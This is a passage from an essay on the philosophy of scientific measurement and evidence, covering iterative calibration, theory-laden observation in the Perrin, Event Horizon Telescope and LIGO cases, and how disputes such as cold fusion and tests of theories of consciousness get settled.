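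But the value the corrections converge on depends on the correction law, and convergence shows only that the answer is consistent with that law, which may be false. If the thermometer reads too low by 2% of the true value, the right answer is about 102.04. A user who believes the figure is 1% will still get 101, 101.01 and 101.0101, and can't detect the mistake from those numbers.

Convergence isn't guaranteed either. If the law were T = 100 − 1.2 × T, the consistent answer would be about 45.5, but a user who started at 100 would get −20, then 124, then −48.8, with the numbers moving further and further apart. So Chang thought it wasn't enough for Joule and Thomson to make one small correction. Someone had to show that the corrections shrink for each gas, and that thermometers containing different gases end up on the same scale.

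Some iterations include a new measurement at every stage, which makes them better tests. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know what temperature two liquids reach when mixed, but the vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, and repeating the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature. Suppose the liquids alone would settle at 60 °C, and the vessel has a tenth of their effect. The mixture settles at 59.1 °C if the vessel starts at 50 °C, and at 59.9 °C if the vessel starts at 59.1 °C. The experimenter doesn't need to know how strong the vessel's effect is, because it disappears when the vessel and the mixture are at the same temperature. This would remove the error from the vessel, but not an error in the thermometer.

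### Is progress enough?

Chang doesn't think iteration needs a secure starting point. He is a coherentist, which means he thinks beliefs support one another, whereas many philosophers have held that knowledge must rest on beliefs that need no further support. A coherent set of beliefs could stay unchanged, so he adds that scientists should judge each stage by whether it improves on the last. His list of possible improvements, given in the NYU notes, includes accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity. He compares this to noticing scratches on his glasses while wearing them, since the glasses are imperfect but still work well enough to show him their flaws.

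He leaves truth off the list because nobody can directly compare a thermometer with the true temperature. He also argues that an abstract quantity such as absolute temperature has no definite values until someone successfully connects the concept to a laboratory procedure.

Critics can accept Chang's history and still think he concedes too much. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that increasing precision depends on the world as well as on scientists' choices. Astronomers could redefine "planet" when Pluto didn't fit, but nobody can redefine away the difference when boiling water reads 100 in one vessel and 101.2 in another. Scientists can choose vessels that give steadier readings, but no choice will help unless there is something stable to measure. Measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, improved from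 two or three significant figures in the early twentieth century to at least nine by 2014. Isaac concludes that successful measurements reveal stable points in the world, whatever people believe those points are.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks scientists agree only because they have decided to. But the steam point was also stable, partly because of dust. A steady reading shows that something is steady, but not what it is or under what conditions it will stay steady. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* adds that many inaccurate measurements can agree because they share a bias. Precision therefore gives scientists a reason to believe they have found something, but they can still be wrong about its value.

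### Van Fraassen's two views and Tal's clocks

Van Fraassen drew a different lesson from thermometry in 2008. Before anyone has built a thermometer, people can ask whether a liquid expands evenly with temperature, but "there is no thermometer to settle that question", he wrote. In his view, people answer "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" together, adjusting each answer to fit the other.

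He thought the circle looks harmless both in hindsight and from Regnault's position. Modern physics can explain why air thermometers worked so well, and Regnault had good reasons to prefer air given what he knew. The circle seems vicious only to someone who demands a starting point with no assumptions. This argument is persuasive about Regnault, but the appeal to modern physics adds less than it seems to, because physicists used thermometers to develop modern theories of heat.

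Eran Tal, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, focuses more on how measurement works today. He distinguishes an instrument's reading, such as the digits on a display, from a result, which is a claim about the thing being measured. People need a model of the instrument and its surroundings to infer a result from a reading, and two people with different models can get different results from the same reading.

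Tal's main example is time. The official second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular kind of radiation from a caesium atom at absolute zero. Nobody can cool an atom that far, so physicists calculate how the difference in temperature affects their clocks and correct for it. Metrologists (specialists in measurement) then calculate the world's official time afterwards, as a weighted average of many atomic clocks. They give more weight to clocks that have stayed close to earlier averages. A clock therefore counts as good if it agrees with an average that similar clocks helped to produce.

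If most of the clocks drifted together, the average would drift with them, and the wrong clocks would get more weight. Metrologists guard against this by checking ordinary atomic clocks against special caesium ones. Tal thinks success in this work is real knowledge, but that it is a mistake to try to separate people's contribution to the stability from nature's. Isaac objects that nobody can make clocks steady by choosing weights. If every clock sped up and slowed down at random, they would go on disagreeing however metrologists averaged them. This seems right, although it shows only that the clocks keep pace with one another. Isaac relies on the caesium atoms to connect the clocks to something outside the system.

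### Measuring without a thermometer

Some researchers hope to use iteration for quantities that still have no accepted standard. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) draws on Kelvin's work to seek a way to measure the strength of statistical evidence. It argues that axioms alone can't show that such a scale is sound, and that scientists have to establish it in stages without ever reaching certainty.

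Consciousness is a harder case. In a typical experiment, a square or diamond flashes on a screen, and a participant reports which it was and then whether they saw it or guessed. Researchers can check the first answer, but they have no instrument for checking the second. Sceptics such as the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argue that without a second valid way to detect consciousness, researchers can't tell which reports are mistaken.

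Michel replies that the people who first used thermoscopes managed with only their imperfect sense of touch. In most cases, people who are better at identifying a shape are more likely to be conscious of it, so accuracy is a rough guide to consciousness. It seems to fail in blindsight, where people say they see nothing in part of their visual field but still guess what is there better than chance. A method based on reports could agree with accuracy in ordinary cases and do better in blindsight, much as thermoscopes did better than touch. Michel doesn't claim that anyone has completed this work.

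The comparison is weakest where one standard has to correct another. Everyone could see that something was wrong when the same water felt both hot and cold, but researchers disagree about blindsight. Some think that people with the condition see faintly but are too cautious to report it.

*Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) describes how iteration might extend to animals, which can't report their experiences. In people, consciousness goes along with certain abilities, such as overriding an automatic response and quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish had the same abilities, and lost them under the same conditions as people do, that would be evidence that fish are conscious. Researchers might also be able to correct people's reports about themselves. In people who report mental images, imagining something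 affects their pupil size and makes frightening stories more frightening. If someone reported vivid images but showed neither effect, researchers would have some reason to doubt the report.

Mckilliam doubts that this will work as well as it did for temperature. Touch, expanding liquids and melting ice all turned out to be related to a single quantity. The abilities that accompany consciousness in people may depend on several processes that only partly overlap, and researchers don't agree on how much each ability matters. If a fish can override an automatic response but is slow to notice that a pattern has changed, researchers may disagree about whether it is conscious, and measuring each ability more precisely won't resolve that disagreement.

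## Can independent methods replace a theory-free one?

People could correct errors in touch, thermoscopes or melting ice by using the other two, because the three rarely go wrong in the same way. Someone with only one method can't do this. Suppose a chemist with only a mercury thermometer wants to know whether mercury expands when heated. The chemist warms a flask of mercury, sees the mercury rise in both the flask and the thermometer, and concludes that it expands. But if mercury shrank when heated, both levels would fall together, and the chemist would still find that mercury takes up more room at higher readings.

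Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, take the thermometer example from Franklin. They call it inferential circularity when someone uses a measurement as evidence for an assumption the measurement relies on. The circularity is harmful if the assumption rules out a contrary result, or makes one very unlikely whether or not the assumption is true. Millikan's assumption about electric charge was harmless in this sense, because his oil-drop results could have contradicted it. Circularity is also risky if nobody can check the measurement in another way. The chemist can check the mercury thermometer against one that measures the electrical resistance of a platinum wire. If mercury shrank with heat, the platinum thermometer would show the flask getting hotter as the mercury fell.

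### An assumption that made no difference

In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kosso suggests that independence from the theory under test might be enough to restore objectivity. Such independence is worth aiming for, but experimenters can sometimes safely do without it, as they did when they looked for the ether.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves back and forth along paths at right angles, and recombined them to make a pattern of light and dark fringes. If the earth moves through the ether at speed v, the light travelling along the direction of motion should cover a slightly longer distance. For paths of length L, the difference is about

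L × v² ÷ c²,

where c is the speed of light. Michelson and Morley's paths were about 11 metres long, and the earth moves round the sun at 30 kilometres per second, so the difference is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ metres. Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees swaps the paths and doubles the effect, which should have moved the fringes by about 0.4 of the distance between them. The actual movement was less than a twentieth of that.

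Some physicists saved the ether by proposing that objects moving through it contract along their direction of motion by just enough to cancel the shift. Michelson had assumed no contraction when he worked out L. The philosopher Ronald Laymon argued in 1988, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, that Michelson could equally well have assumed contraction. Although the proposed contraction of about five parts in a billion would cancel the shift, including it in L would have changed that length by only 55 nanometres, and the shift calculated from it by about two billionths of a fringe.

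Morley and Dayton Miller later tested for contraction, but they assumed there was none when they determined the length of their apparatus. This assumed an answer to the very question they were testing, yet it did no harm. So independence from the theory under test isn't strictly necessary, as long as someone can show that the assumption has too small an effect to matter.

### Many routes to one number

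Agreement between methods that rest on different assumptions is called robustness. Skaer's two microscopes are a small example. The most famous is the French physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of molecules, which many scientists still doubted in 1900.

Perrin suspended tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, in water. If water molecules keep the grains afloat by jostling them, the grains should thin out with height, just as air does. In one series, he found relative numbers of about 100, 47, 23 and 12 at levels 30 thousandths of a millimetre apart, so the number roughly halved at each step. Air at room temperature would halve in density about every 6 kilometres, a distance 200 million times as large. According to kinetic theory, each grain must therefore be about 200 million times as heavy as an average air molecule. After allowing for the buoyancy of the water, a grain weighed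 about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams, which makes an air molecule about 4.15 × 10⁻²³ grams. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, which for air is 29 grams:

29 ÷ (4.15 × 10⁻²³) ≈ 7 × 10²³.

Taken alone, this number is weak evidence for molecules. The calculation assumes that they exist, and if the grains had halved every 60 thousandths of a millimetre, it would simply have given a different number. But in a book of 1913, Perrin listed thirteen values from his own and other people's work, including these:

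| What was measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| How grains thin out with height | 6.83 |
| How far grains wander | 6.88 |
| How grains rotate | 6.5 |
| Light given off by hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 6.0 |
| Helium produced by radioactivity | 6.4 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 7.5 |

Jean Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number all fell between 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. If there were no molecules, it would be very hard to explain why calculations based on the blue of the sky and on the radioactivity of radium give nearly the same number.

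The accepted value of Avogadro's number is now 6.022 × 10²³. Perrin's list included four values from the motion of grains, all between 8% and 15% too high. The four calculations all used the size of the grains, so an error in that size could have affected them all, though not by the same amount. The agreement was much better evidence that molecules exist than for the second digit of Avogadro's number.

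### When the methods share a mistake

Suppose that three methods are completely independent, and that each has a 10% chance of giving the same wrong answer. The probability that all three mislead is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the methods share a flaw that would mislead all of them. The probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

about fifty times as high. A fourth method would cut the first figure to 0.0001, but the second only to about 0.050. Researchers in this position would do better to look for the shared flaw than to add more methods.

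Researchers may not know where to look if everyone in the field makes the same assumption. *Experience as a Process* (Norton 2025) describes how Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium, element 92, with neutrons in 1934. One of the products lost half its radioactivity every 13 minutes. Chemical tests showed that it wasn't uranium or any of a long list of slightly lighter elements, so Fermi suggested that he might have made element 93. Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin spent years developing the idea.

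Both groups had assumed that a neutron could change an atom's atomic number by only one or two. In 1939 Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that a uranium nucleus can split into two much lighter ones. Fermi's tests could not have ruled this out. The chemist Ida Noddack had raised the possibility in 1934, but she had no evidence for it and few people paid attention. The two laboratories' agreement had added little support for their conclusion, because both relied on the same list of possible reactions.

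### Measuring a black hole

In 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope team used eight radio telescopes around the world as a single instrument, and in 2019 it published an image of the centre of the galaxy M87. The image shows a bright ring around a dark area, as general relativity predicts for a black hole. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, point out that there is no second such instrument to repeat the observation. Eight telescopes form at most 28 pairs, and each pair supplies only part of the information needed for an image, so very many images would fit the data. The team therefore reconstructed the image with three different methods, and all three produced a ring.

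This agreement would mean little if the methods produced a ring from any data, so the team also tried them on simulated sources without a ring. Elder (2024), in *Theory-mediated detection of novel phenomena in astrophysics*, describes what can happen without such a test. In 2022 some astronomers claimed to have found in the M87 data a thinner "photon ring", made of light that had gone at least halfway round the black hole before escaping. Their method fitted the data with a thin ring plus a flexible pattern for the remaining glow. Another group, which included members of the original team, then tried the method on simulated data with the photon ring removed, and it still found one.

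The critics thought that a detection should assume as little theory as possible. Elder disagrees, because LIGO's most sensitive searches also look for a shape predicted by theory. LIGO's noise does not systematically resemble that shape, whereas the glow around M87's black hole is shaped like a ring. Elder suggests that astronomers could make a more secure detection by using more theory, such as predictions about how the photon ring's light is polarised. This seems right, because the method failed by being unable to produce a negative result, and a vaguer model of the ring would not necessarily have fixed that.

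General relativity plays a larger part in the team's estimate of the black hole's mass. The ring is about 42 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond) across, roughly the apparent size of an orange on the moon. To get a mass from this, astronomers need to know how the ring's width compares with the black hole's gravitational radius, a length proportional to its mass. Simulations based on general relativity put the ratio at about 11, so the gravitational radius is

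42 ÷ 11 ≈ 3.8 microarcseconds.

At M87's distance, that corresponds to a mass 6.5 billion times the sun's. The team's three estimates of the radius agreed, but all three used the same library of simulations, so the team advised caution.

### When independent methods disagree

Astronomers had also estimated the mass without using the ring, from the speeds of stars and gas near the centre of M87. The estimate from the stars was about 6.2 billion times the sun's mass, and the estimate from the gas was about 3.5 billion. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued in 2009 that such disagreements are common, and that philosophers who praise robustness have little to say about them. His example was influenza, which some studies suggest spreads mainly through the air and others suggest spreads mainly by contact. Scientists have no general rule for combining different kinds of evidence that conflict, and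 counting the methods on each side would be a poor way to decide.

For M87, the disagreement affects whether relativity passes a test. With a ratio of 11, the ring should be about 40 microarcseconds wide if the mass estimate from the stars is right, and about 23 if the estimate from the gas is right. The image fits the first figure well. But an astronomer who prefers the stellar estimate because it fits the image can't also use the match as independent support for relativity. The lower estimate assumed that the gas moves in simple circles, and one suggested explanation for the disagreement is that it doesn't. Astronomers can investigate that by studying the gas, without using the ring.

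Stegenga's objection therefore limits what robustness can do, but a second method can still be useful. Without the gas measurements, astronomers would have had less reason to question their assumptions about either method.

### Using relativity to test relativity

LIGO's physicists use general relativity at two stages. In the first, they search the data for signal shapes that the theory predicts. They can check this stage with a search for bursts of any shape, which detected the 2015 signal without using those predictions. Noise more easily causes false detections in the burst search, so each search makes up for a weakness in the other.

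They then work out the black holes' masses and spins by finding which values would, according to relativity, produce the observed wave. Doboszewski and Elder consider this the most worrying case in their study. Nobody can repeat a merger, and the wave is normally the only evidence of it. No earlier observation had tested relativity where gravity is so strong and changes so fast. If the theory fails there, physicists may infer the wrong masses, and those masses could hide the failure.

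Doboszewski and Elder describe five strategies for reducing this kind of risk. Scientists can look for independent evidence, as astronomers did with the stars and gas in M87, but LIGO's physicists can't do this for a single black hole merger. Scientists can also vary their assumptions and widen their stated uncertainty to cover all the results. The Event Horizon Telescope team did something similar when it blurred its sharper images to match the least sharp. But if LIGO's physicists allowed for every theory of gravity, they would learn very little from their mass estimates.

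The remaining strategies are more useful to LIGO. Physicists can compare the data with the predictions of a specific rival theory, although few rivals are developed well enough to predict the wave from a merger. They can also look for an effect that many rivals share. If the merging objects had surfaces, for instance, part of the wave might bounce off and arrive later as an echo, but searches have not established any echoes. Or they can add to relativity's predictions adjustable terms that should equal zero if the theory is right. The data could favour other values even if nobody had proposed a theory to explain them, but so far the data have been consistent with zero.

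The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further checks. In one, physicists subtract the best-fitting wave from the data and see whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise. In the other, they estimate the original masses and spins from the early part of the signal, when the objects are still circling each other. They then use relativity to calculate what the merged black hole should be like and see whether the end of the signal agrees. Physicists assume relativity at every step, but the two parts of the signal could still have disagreed.

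Neither check can detect every failure. A merger that violates relativity might produce the same wave that relativity predicts for black holes with different masses. Subtracting the predicted wave from the data would then leave only noise, and both parts of the signal would give the same wrong masses. Doboszewski and Elder's optimism about theory-laden observations of black holes seems justified for violations that would produce a wave relativity doesn't predict for any merger, but less so for violations that look like a change in mass.

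### Explaining what is left over

Astronomers faced a similar problem with Newton's theory, which they used for two centuries to analyse the observations that tested it. The philosopher George Smith argued in 2014 that this process, which he called "closing the loop", produced very strong evidence for the theory. Astronomers calculated an orbit from the bodies they knew about, compared it with observations, and looked for a physical cause of any discrepancy. They then added that cause to the calculation. As their observations became more precise, they found smaller discrepancies and repeated the process.

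In the eighteenth century, Jupiter seemed to be gradually speeding up and Saturn slowing down. In 1785 Laplace showed that their pull on each other could explain both changes, without a new force or an unseen planet. Five of Jupiter's orbits take about 59.3 years and two of Saturn's take about 58.9, so the planets keep returning to nearly the same positions and the small pulls add up. The effect reverses over a cycle of about 900 years. Neptune's pull later explained the drift of Uranus, and the slowing of the earth's rotation explained part of the moon's apparent speed-up. If Newton's theory had been badly wrong, astronomers would probably have found many discrepancies with no identifiable cause.

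Astronomers eventually found some of the best evidence against Newton's theory in Mercury's orbit, and they relied on the theory to find it. The orbit's closest point to the sun moves by about 575 arcseconds per century relative to the stars, and the pull of the other planets explains about 532 of them. Astronomers could identify the other 43 only by trusting Newton's theory enough to calculate the 532 and subtract them.

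### Does evidence need a theory-free endpoint?

In *The Terminal Obsession*, Norton argues that empiricists and their critics have both worried too much about finding pure observations. He regards experience as a physical process that connects a thing to a record of it, such as light travelling from a star through a telescope to a photograph. Scientists can describe this process at many stages, none of which has to be free of all theory. When two theories are in dispute, scientists can go back, much as Boyd proposed, to a stage they can describe without assuming either one. Norton calls this "winding back".

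His examples include an experiment that Einstein considered important for special relativity. In 1851 Fizeau measured the speed of light in moving water. Light travels through still water at c ÷ n, where n is about 1.33. When the water flowed at speed v in the same direction as the light, Fizeau found that the light gained only

v × (1 − 1 ÷ n²),

or about 0.44 of the water's speed. He took this to mean that the water dragged some of the ether along. Relativity's rule for combining the two speeds gives nearly the same answer without any ether:

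(c/n + v) ÷ (1 + v/(nc)) ≈ c/n + v(1 − 1/n²).

To use Fizeau's result, Einstein needed the speed of the water, its effect on the speed of light, and the amount by which still water bends light. Physicists could measure all of these without deciding whether the ether exists. Similarly, when Miller reported in the 1920s that he had detected the ether, both sides agreed that his fringe movements would count against Einstein if they were real. Einstein suspected that uneven temperatures in the apparatus had caused them.

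Norton also shows that scientists can examine the process behind a human observation. Eighteenth-century astronomers timed stars as they crossed a line in the telescope. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, found that his assistant recorded these crossings between 0.5 and 0.8 seconds later than he did, and dismissed him. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel realised that careful observers consistently differ in this way. Astronomers later measured each person's error using artificial stars with known crossing times. They could therefore check and correct a report of seeing a star cross the line instead of having to accept it as a foundation. In *small-e empiricism, Briefly*, Norton (2026) accordingly treats being close to experience as a matter of degree.

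This is a persuasive reply to the argument that evidence can't decide between theories because no result is theory-free. But winding back, like Boyd's proposal, depends on good records. In the 1920s Michelson measured the speed of light between two mountains in California, but seismic activity later turned out to have made the distance uncertain. Physicists know why the result is unreliable, but they can only partly correct it.

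Going back to data that are neutral between rival theories can also lose information. LIGO's record of how its arms changed length is neutral between relativity and its rivals, but it doesn't give the masses of any black holes. Physicists who reject relativity can start again from that record, but to get masses they need another theory that predicts the waves that merging black holes produce.

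## How often do experiments settle disputes?

Scientists can check a disputed result using neutral data or an independent method, but some disputes continue anyway. No complete list of scientific disputes exists, so nobody can count how many ended because of an experiment. The famous cases are a poor sample because disputes with clear endings make better stories. Better evidence comes from closely recorded disputes and from projects in which many researchers repeated the same experiments or analysed the same data.

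### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, so that the deuterium collected inside a palladium rod. They said the rod gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. The claim made headlines around the world, but other scientists couldn't readily repeat the result (Greshko, 2019).

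Physicists were suspicious because Fleischmann and Pons were still alive. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, they release about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, and about half of these reactions produce a neutron. One watt of heat from fusion should therefore come with

0.5 × 1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 9 × 10¹¹

neutrons per second, enough to kill someone standing a metre away within an hour. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 per second.

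In April, groups at Georgia Tech and Texas A&M announced they had confirmed parts of the claim. The Georgia group withdrew its announcement within days, after finding that its neutron detector reacted to heat, and the Texas group later blamed its extra heat on faulty wiring. On 1 May, researchers from Caltech told a physics meeting in Baltimore that they had found no extra heat, no neutrons and no other products of fusion. Most physicists stopped taking the claim seriously around then, less than six weeks after the press conference.

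Michael Salamon, a physicist at the University of Utah, put detectors beside Pons's own cells for five weeks, so supporters couldn't blame his results on badly built cells, as they could with the Caltech group's. In 1990 his team reported no sign of any known fusion reaction. Some supporters then proposed an unknown reaction that gives off heat but hardly any neutrons. This fitted Salamon's result, but it left heat as the main evidence, and heat is much easier to mismeasure. Others said the critics hadn't forced enough deuterium into the palladium. According to Discover Magazine's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, researchers at SRI International in California detected extra heat in the 1990s only when they packed the metal with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold, which is hard to maintain long enough to measure reliably.

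In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion. Physics World reports that it spent $10 million on a team of about 30 researchers because the early failures might have been due to technical problems. The team found no evidence of the effect and published its results in *Nature* as *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). It still thought some conditions needed more study before anyone could rule cold fusion out entirely.

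That caution is reasonable, but the new results mostly support the 1989 verdict. The New World considers the team vindicated by a later paper in *Nature*, because the team had argued that hydrogen inside palladium was worth studying whether or not cold fusion was possible. For that paper, researchers fired deuterium at palladium and raised the fusion rate by about 15% by loading more deuterium into the metal electrically. The apparatus used vastly more energy than the fusion released, so the result doesn't support Fleischmann and Pons's claim.

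### A contest between theories of consciousness

Cold fusion caught scientists unprepared, so they had to argue about what counted as a fair test while they were running the tests. Consciousness researchers tried to agree on this beforehand. The Templeton World Charity Foundation set up several "adversarial collaborations", in which supporters of rival theories commit to predictions before anyone collects data.

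The first of these compared integrated information theory (IIT) with global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). IIT holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another as a whole, a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect to find this network mainly at the back of the brain's cortex. GNWT holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. Its supporters give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

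In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. They scanned the brains of 120 people, recorded magnetic fields outside the heads of 102, and used electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy. Supporters of the theories helped design the study but did not collect or analyse the data. For the scans and magnetic recordings, the team settled its methods using a third of the data, then tested the predictions on the rest.

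| Question | IIT | GNWT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Mostly at the back | Also at the front | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| When is it active? | For as long as the picture lasts | In bursts when the picture appears and disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, but the front showed no burst when it disappeared |
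| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Visual areas and the front, briefly | Neither pattern appeared on the agreed measure |

The team declined to name a winner. The missing burst was the clearest problem for GNWT. None of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted response at both the start and the end of a picture. Ten electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect such a response. IIT passed the timing test, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the picture lasted. Its main failure was the lack of sustained synchrony. On a different measure that the team added later, the electrodes showed brief links between visual areas and the front of the brain, as GNWT predicted.

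### Were the excuses legitimate?

IIT's supporters blamed the synchrony result on poor sampling, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas their prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that Ferrante and colleagues had loosened their rule for including electrodes, but the team had already found similar results with the stricter rule. The complaint about sampling is harder to dismiss, and researchers can test it by recording from more places. IIT's supporters also suggested that they had predicted the wrong frequency. The electrodes picked up synchrony at lower frequencies, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds, so changing the frequency alone wouldn't make the prediction correct.

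Stanislas Dehaene, writing for GNWT, also blamed limited electrode coverage and questioned whether participants were conscious of each picture for its full duration. *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) points out that all sides had agreed beforehand to assume they were. A separate memory test had confirmed that people consciously saw the pictures, but someone can see a picture without noticing the moment it disappears. Dehaene's doubt about duration may therefore be justified, though he raised it only after the result.

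Supporters of GNWT have since revised the prediction. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in macaques and mice that will record individual neurons and interfere with the prefrontal cortex. According to the protocol, ignition at the end of a stimulus "is not a direct prediction of GNWT", because it should happen only if the subject notices the ending. GNWT can now pass the timing test without this ignition, while IIT still needs sustained synchrony at the back of the brain to pass the test of connections.

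Popper's rule is that a change to a theory is legitimate if it makes the theory easier to test. IIT's supporters have satisfied it by retesting almost the same claim with better instruments. The change to GNWT could satisfy it too, if someone compared people who noticed a picture disappear with people who didn't. But in the animal study, GNWT is only weakly committed to predicting the final burst, so for now the change has made the theory harder to refute.

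Chis-Ciure is more worried about how supporters describe success. Dehaene treated the burst at the start of each picture as confirming GNWT's central idea, but blamed the failures on measurement. Chis-Ciure calls this a "one-way evidential ratchet" and proposes that a success should support only the parts of a theory that the matching failure would have counted against. Supporters may revise a theory, but the revised version needs its own evidence. This rule seems fair, and researchers could apply it by stating before the experiment which part of the theory each result would support or undermine.

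Researchers have begun to write down more in advance. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from another adversarial collaboration, registers a Bayesian method for scoring the theories' predictions. Other researchers doubt that the contest addresses the right question. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the 2025 experiment, say the field has reached an impasse because researchers assume that experience is a continuous stream. If they are right, a picture that stays on a screen for 1.5 seconds need not produce 1.5 seconds of experience, and both theories' predictions about timing would need rethinking. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports that senior researchers Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen now argue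 that such theories haven't proved their worth.

### The same data, many answers

The two camps in the consciousness study had reputations to protect, so their disagreement might reflect loyalty more than uncertainty. In other projects, many teams have analyzed the same data, and most of them had little at stake.

*Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2018 study in which 29 teams analysed the same data to see whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of higher odds for darker-skinned players, and nine didn't.

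The other study, published in 2020, had 70 teams test nine hypotheses using brain scans of 108 people. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others, only about 6% did. Teams disagreed more about the remaining five, for which 21% to 37% reported a significant result. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. The teams' maps of brain activity often agreed much better than their conclusions did, so some of the disagreement came from turning similar measurements into a yes or a no.

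Gould and colleagues recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists. Some teams studied whether young blue tits grow less when they have more siblings in the nest. On average they found that the birds do, but individual estimates ranged from a large reduction in growth to a statistically significant increase. The other teams studied whether grass affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. On average they found little effect, though about a third of the results were statistically significant in either direction. Peer reviewers, who rated the methods without seeing the results, did not rate analyses with unusual results any lower.

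Part of the spread probably comes from vague questions. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* describes a re-analysis of the red-card study that found four interpretations of what the teams had been asked. The ecologists also had to decide for themselves how to measure "growth". A physicist measuring the speed of a neutrino has far less choice about what to measure.

### Repeating the experiment

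Researchers who analyse old data can at least agree on what the data are. Repeating an experiment also tests whether the effect appears again. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 studies. Nearly all the originals had found a significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. A cancer biology project repeated 50 experiments and found that the typical effect was 85% smaller than in the original. In 2025 a network of Brazilian laboratories reported on 47 experiments from the country's biomedical research, of which between 15% and 45% replicated, depending on the criterion. The SCORE project retested claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and confirmed about half.

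A failed repeat can start a dispute as easily as end one, so these figures don't measure how often experiments settle disputes. For example, psychologists had long believed that using willpower on one task leaves people with less for the next. In 2016, 23 laboratories found almost no effect, and some supporters raised the legitimate objection that the task had been a bad choice. One of them, Kathleen Vohs, then led a test in 36 laboratories with tasks that experts on the effect had helped to choose, and it also found almost no effect.

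No comparable survey of physics experiments exists, but in 2017 the physicist David Bailey compared 41,000 published measurements from physics, medicine and other fields. Measurements of the same quantity disagreed by large margins far more often than their stated uncertainties implied. Physicists were no better than medical researchers at judging their own uncertainty, but they reduced it much faster. This may be an important reason why their disputes end sooner, since a mistaken estimate does less lasting harm if the next experiment is ten times as precise.

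Scientific disputes can last months or decades. Physicists took about eight months to reject the claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and about six years to reject Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Geologists took around half a century to accept that continents move. David Hull and colleagues studied 67 British scientists and found that about three-quarters had accepted evolution within ten years of Darwin publishing *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how soon they accepted it, so evolution didn't gain acceptance simply because older scientists died.

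### Negotiation or an iron rule?

Sociologists of knowledge have argued that evidence always leaves room for disagreement, so scientists' interests and negotiations must help to explain why a dispute closes. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied Roger Guillemin's hormone laboratory in California, described in 1979 how a claim becomes a fact when scientists persuade one another to stop qualifying it. (Laudan's reply, that leaving room for disagreement doesn't make every option equally reasonable, still applies.)

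The philosopher Michael Strevens offers another explanation in *The Knowledge Machine* (2020). He agrees with the sociologists that scientists interpret evidence differently, according to their ambitions, tastes and hunches about which assumptions are plausible. But he thinks they follow an "iron rule" that only empirical tests count in official argument, such as in journals. A scientist may privately prefer a theory because it is beautiful or fits a religion, but has to do an experiment to win the argument. Strevens also uses the example of Guillemin's team, which processed hundreds of thousands of pieces of sheep brain to obtain about a milligram of one hormone, because nothing else would have convinced their rivals. He expects such work to produce so much detailed evidence that people with very different hunches eventually agree.

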